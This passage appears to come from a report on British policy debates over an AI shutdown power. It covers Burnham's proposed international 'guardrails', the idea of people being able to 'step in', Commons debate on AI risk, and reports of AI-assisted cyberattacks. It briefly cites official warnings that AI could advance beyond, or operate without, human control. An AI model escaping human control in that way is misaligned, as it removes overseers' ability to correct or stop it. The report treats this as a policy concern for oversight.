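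Burnham also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to IBTimes UK, the Centre found in its guidance that attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and that AI had mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This supports the government's preference for better security, since repairing those weaknesses would stop many of the attacks. But faster attacks also support the case for preparing a shutdown in advance, because officials will have less time during an attack to work out which law applies.

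### Burnham's promise that people could "step in"

At the same hearing Burnham called for an international agreement on four "guardrails", aiming to sign a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The first guardrail, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is that AI does what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The others concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. AISI had just warned him by letter that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it.

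Burnham came closest to endorsing a shutdown power with the words "step in", but he did not make clear who "we" are. If "we" means developers, the guardrail would require companies to build models they can stop. If it means governments, ministers would need legal authority over the companies and their data centres. Burnham announced no such authority for Britain, and nothing in the guardrails withdrew the September refusal.

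At home, the Prime Minister announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and asked AI companies to be open about the risks. Stuart Harvey, who runs the company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency "a condition of operating here", because the companies were unlikely to let the world examine their models voluntarily (*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Unlike a power over data centres in Slough, such a condition might reach a developer in California that wants British customers. But it would also be more likely to make companies release their best models elsewhere first.

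Some supporters of the kill switch were now also concentrating on international rules. On 19 November, Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP who signed Sobel's amendment in May, led a Commons debate on the risks of AI and argued that regulation had fallen behind the technology. After the attack on the DWP, Lake welcomed Burnham's plan and urged countries to agree common standards, because "AI systems do not respect national borders", according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. The Cabinet Office had made a similar point in September when it argued against the kill switch.

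Lake's remark does not mean he had given up on a British power. A treaty might oblige every country to be able to stop a dangerous system, but someone in each country would still have to give the order, and someone in the data centre would have to know how to carry it out. If the Manchester Compact gives governments a duty to step in, ministers may need to ask Parliament for much of what Sobel proposed.
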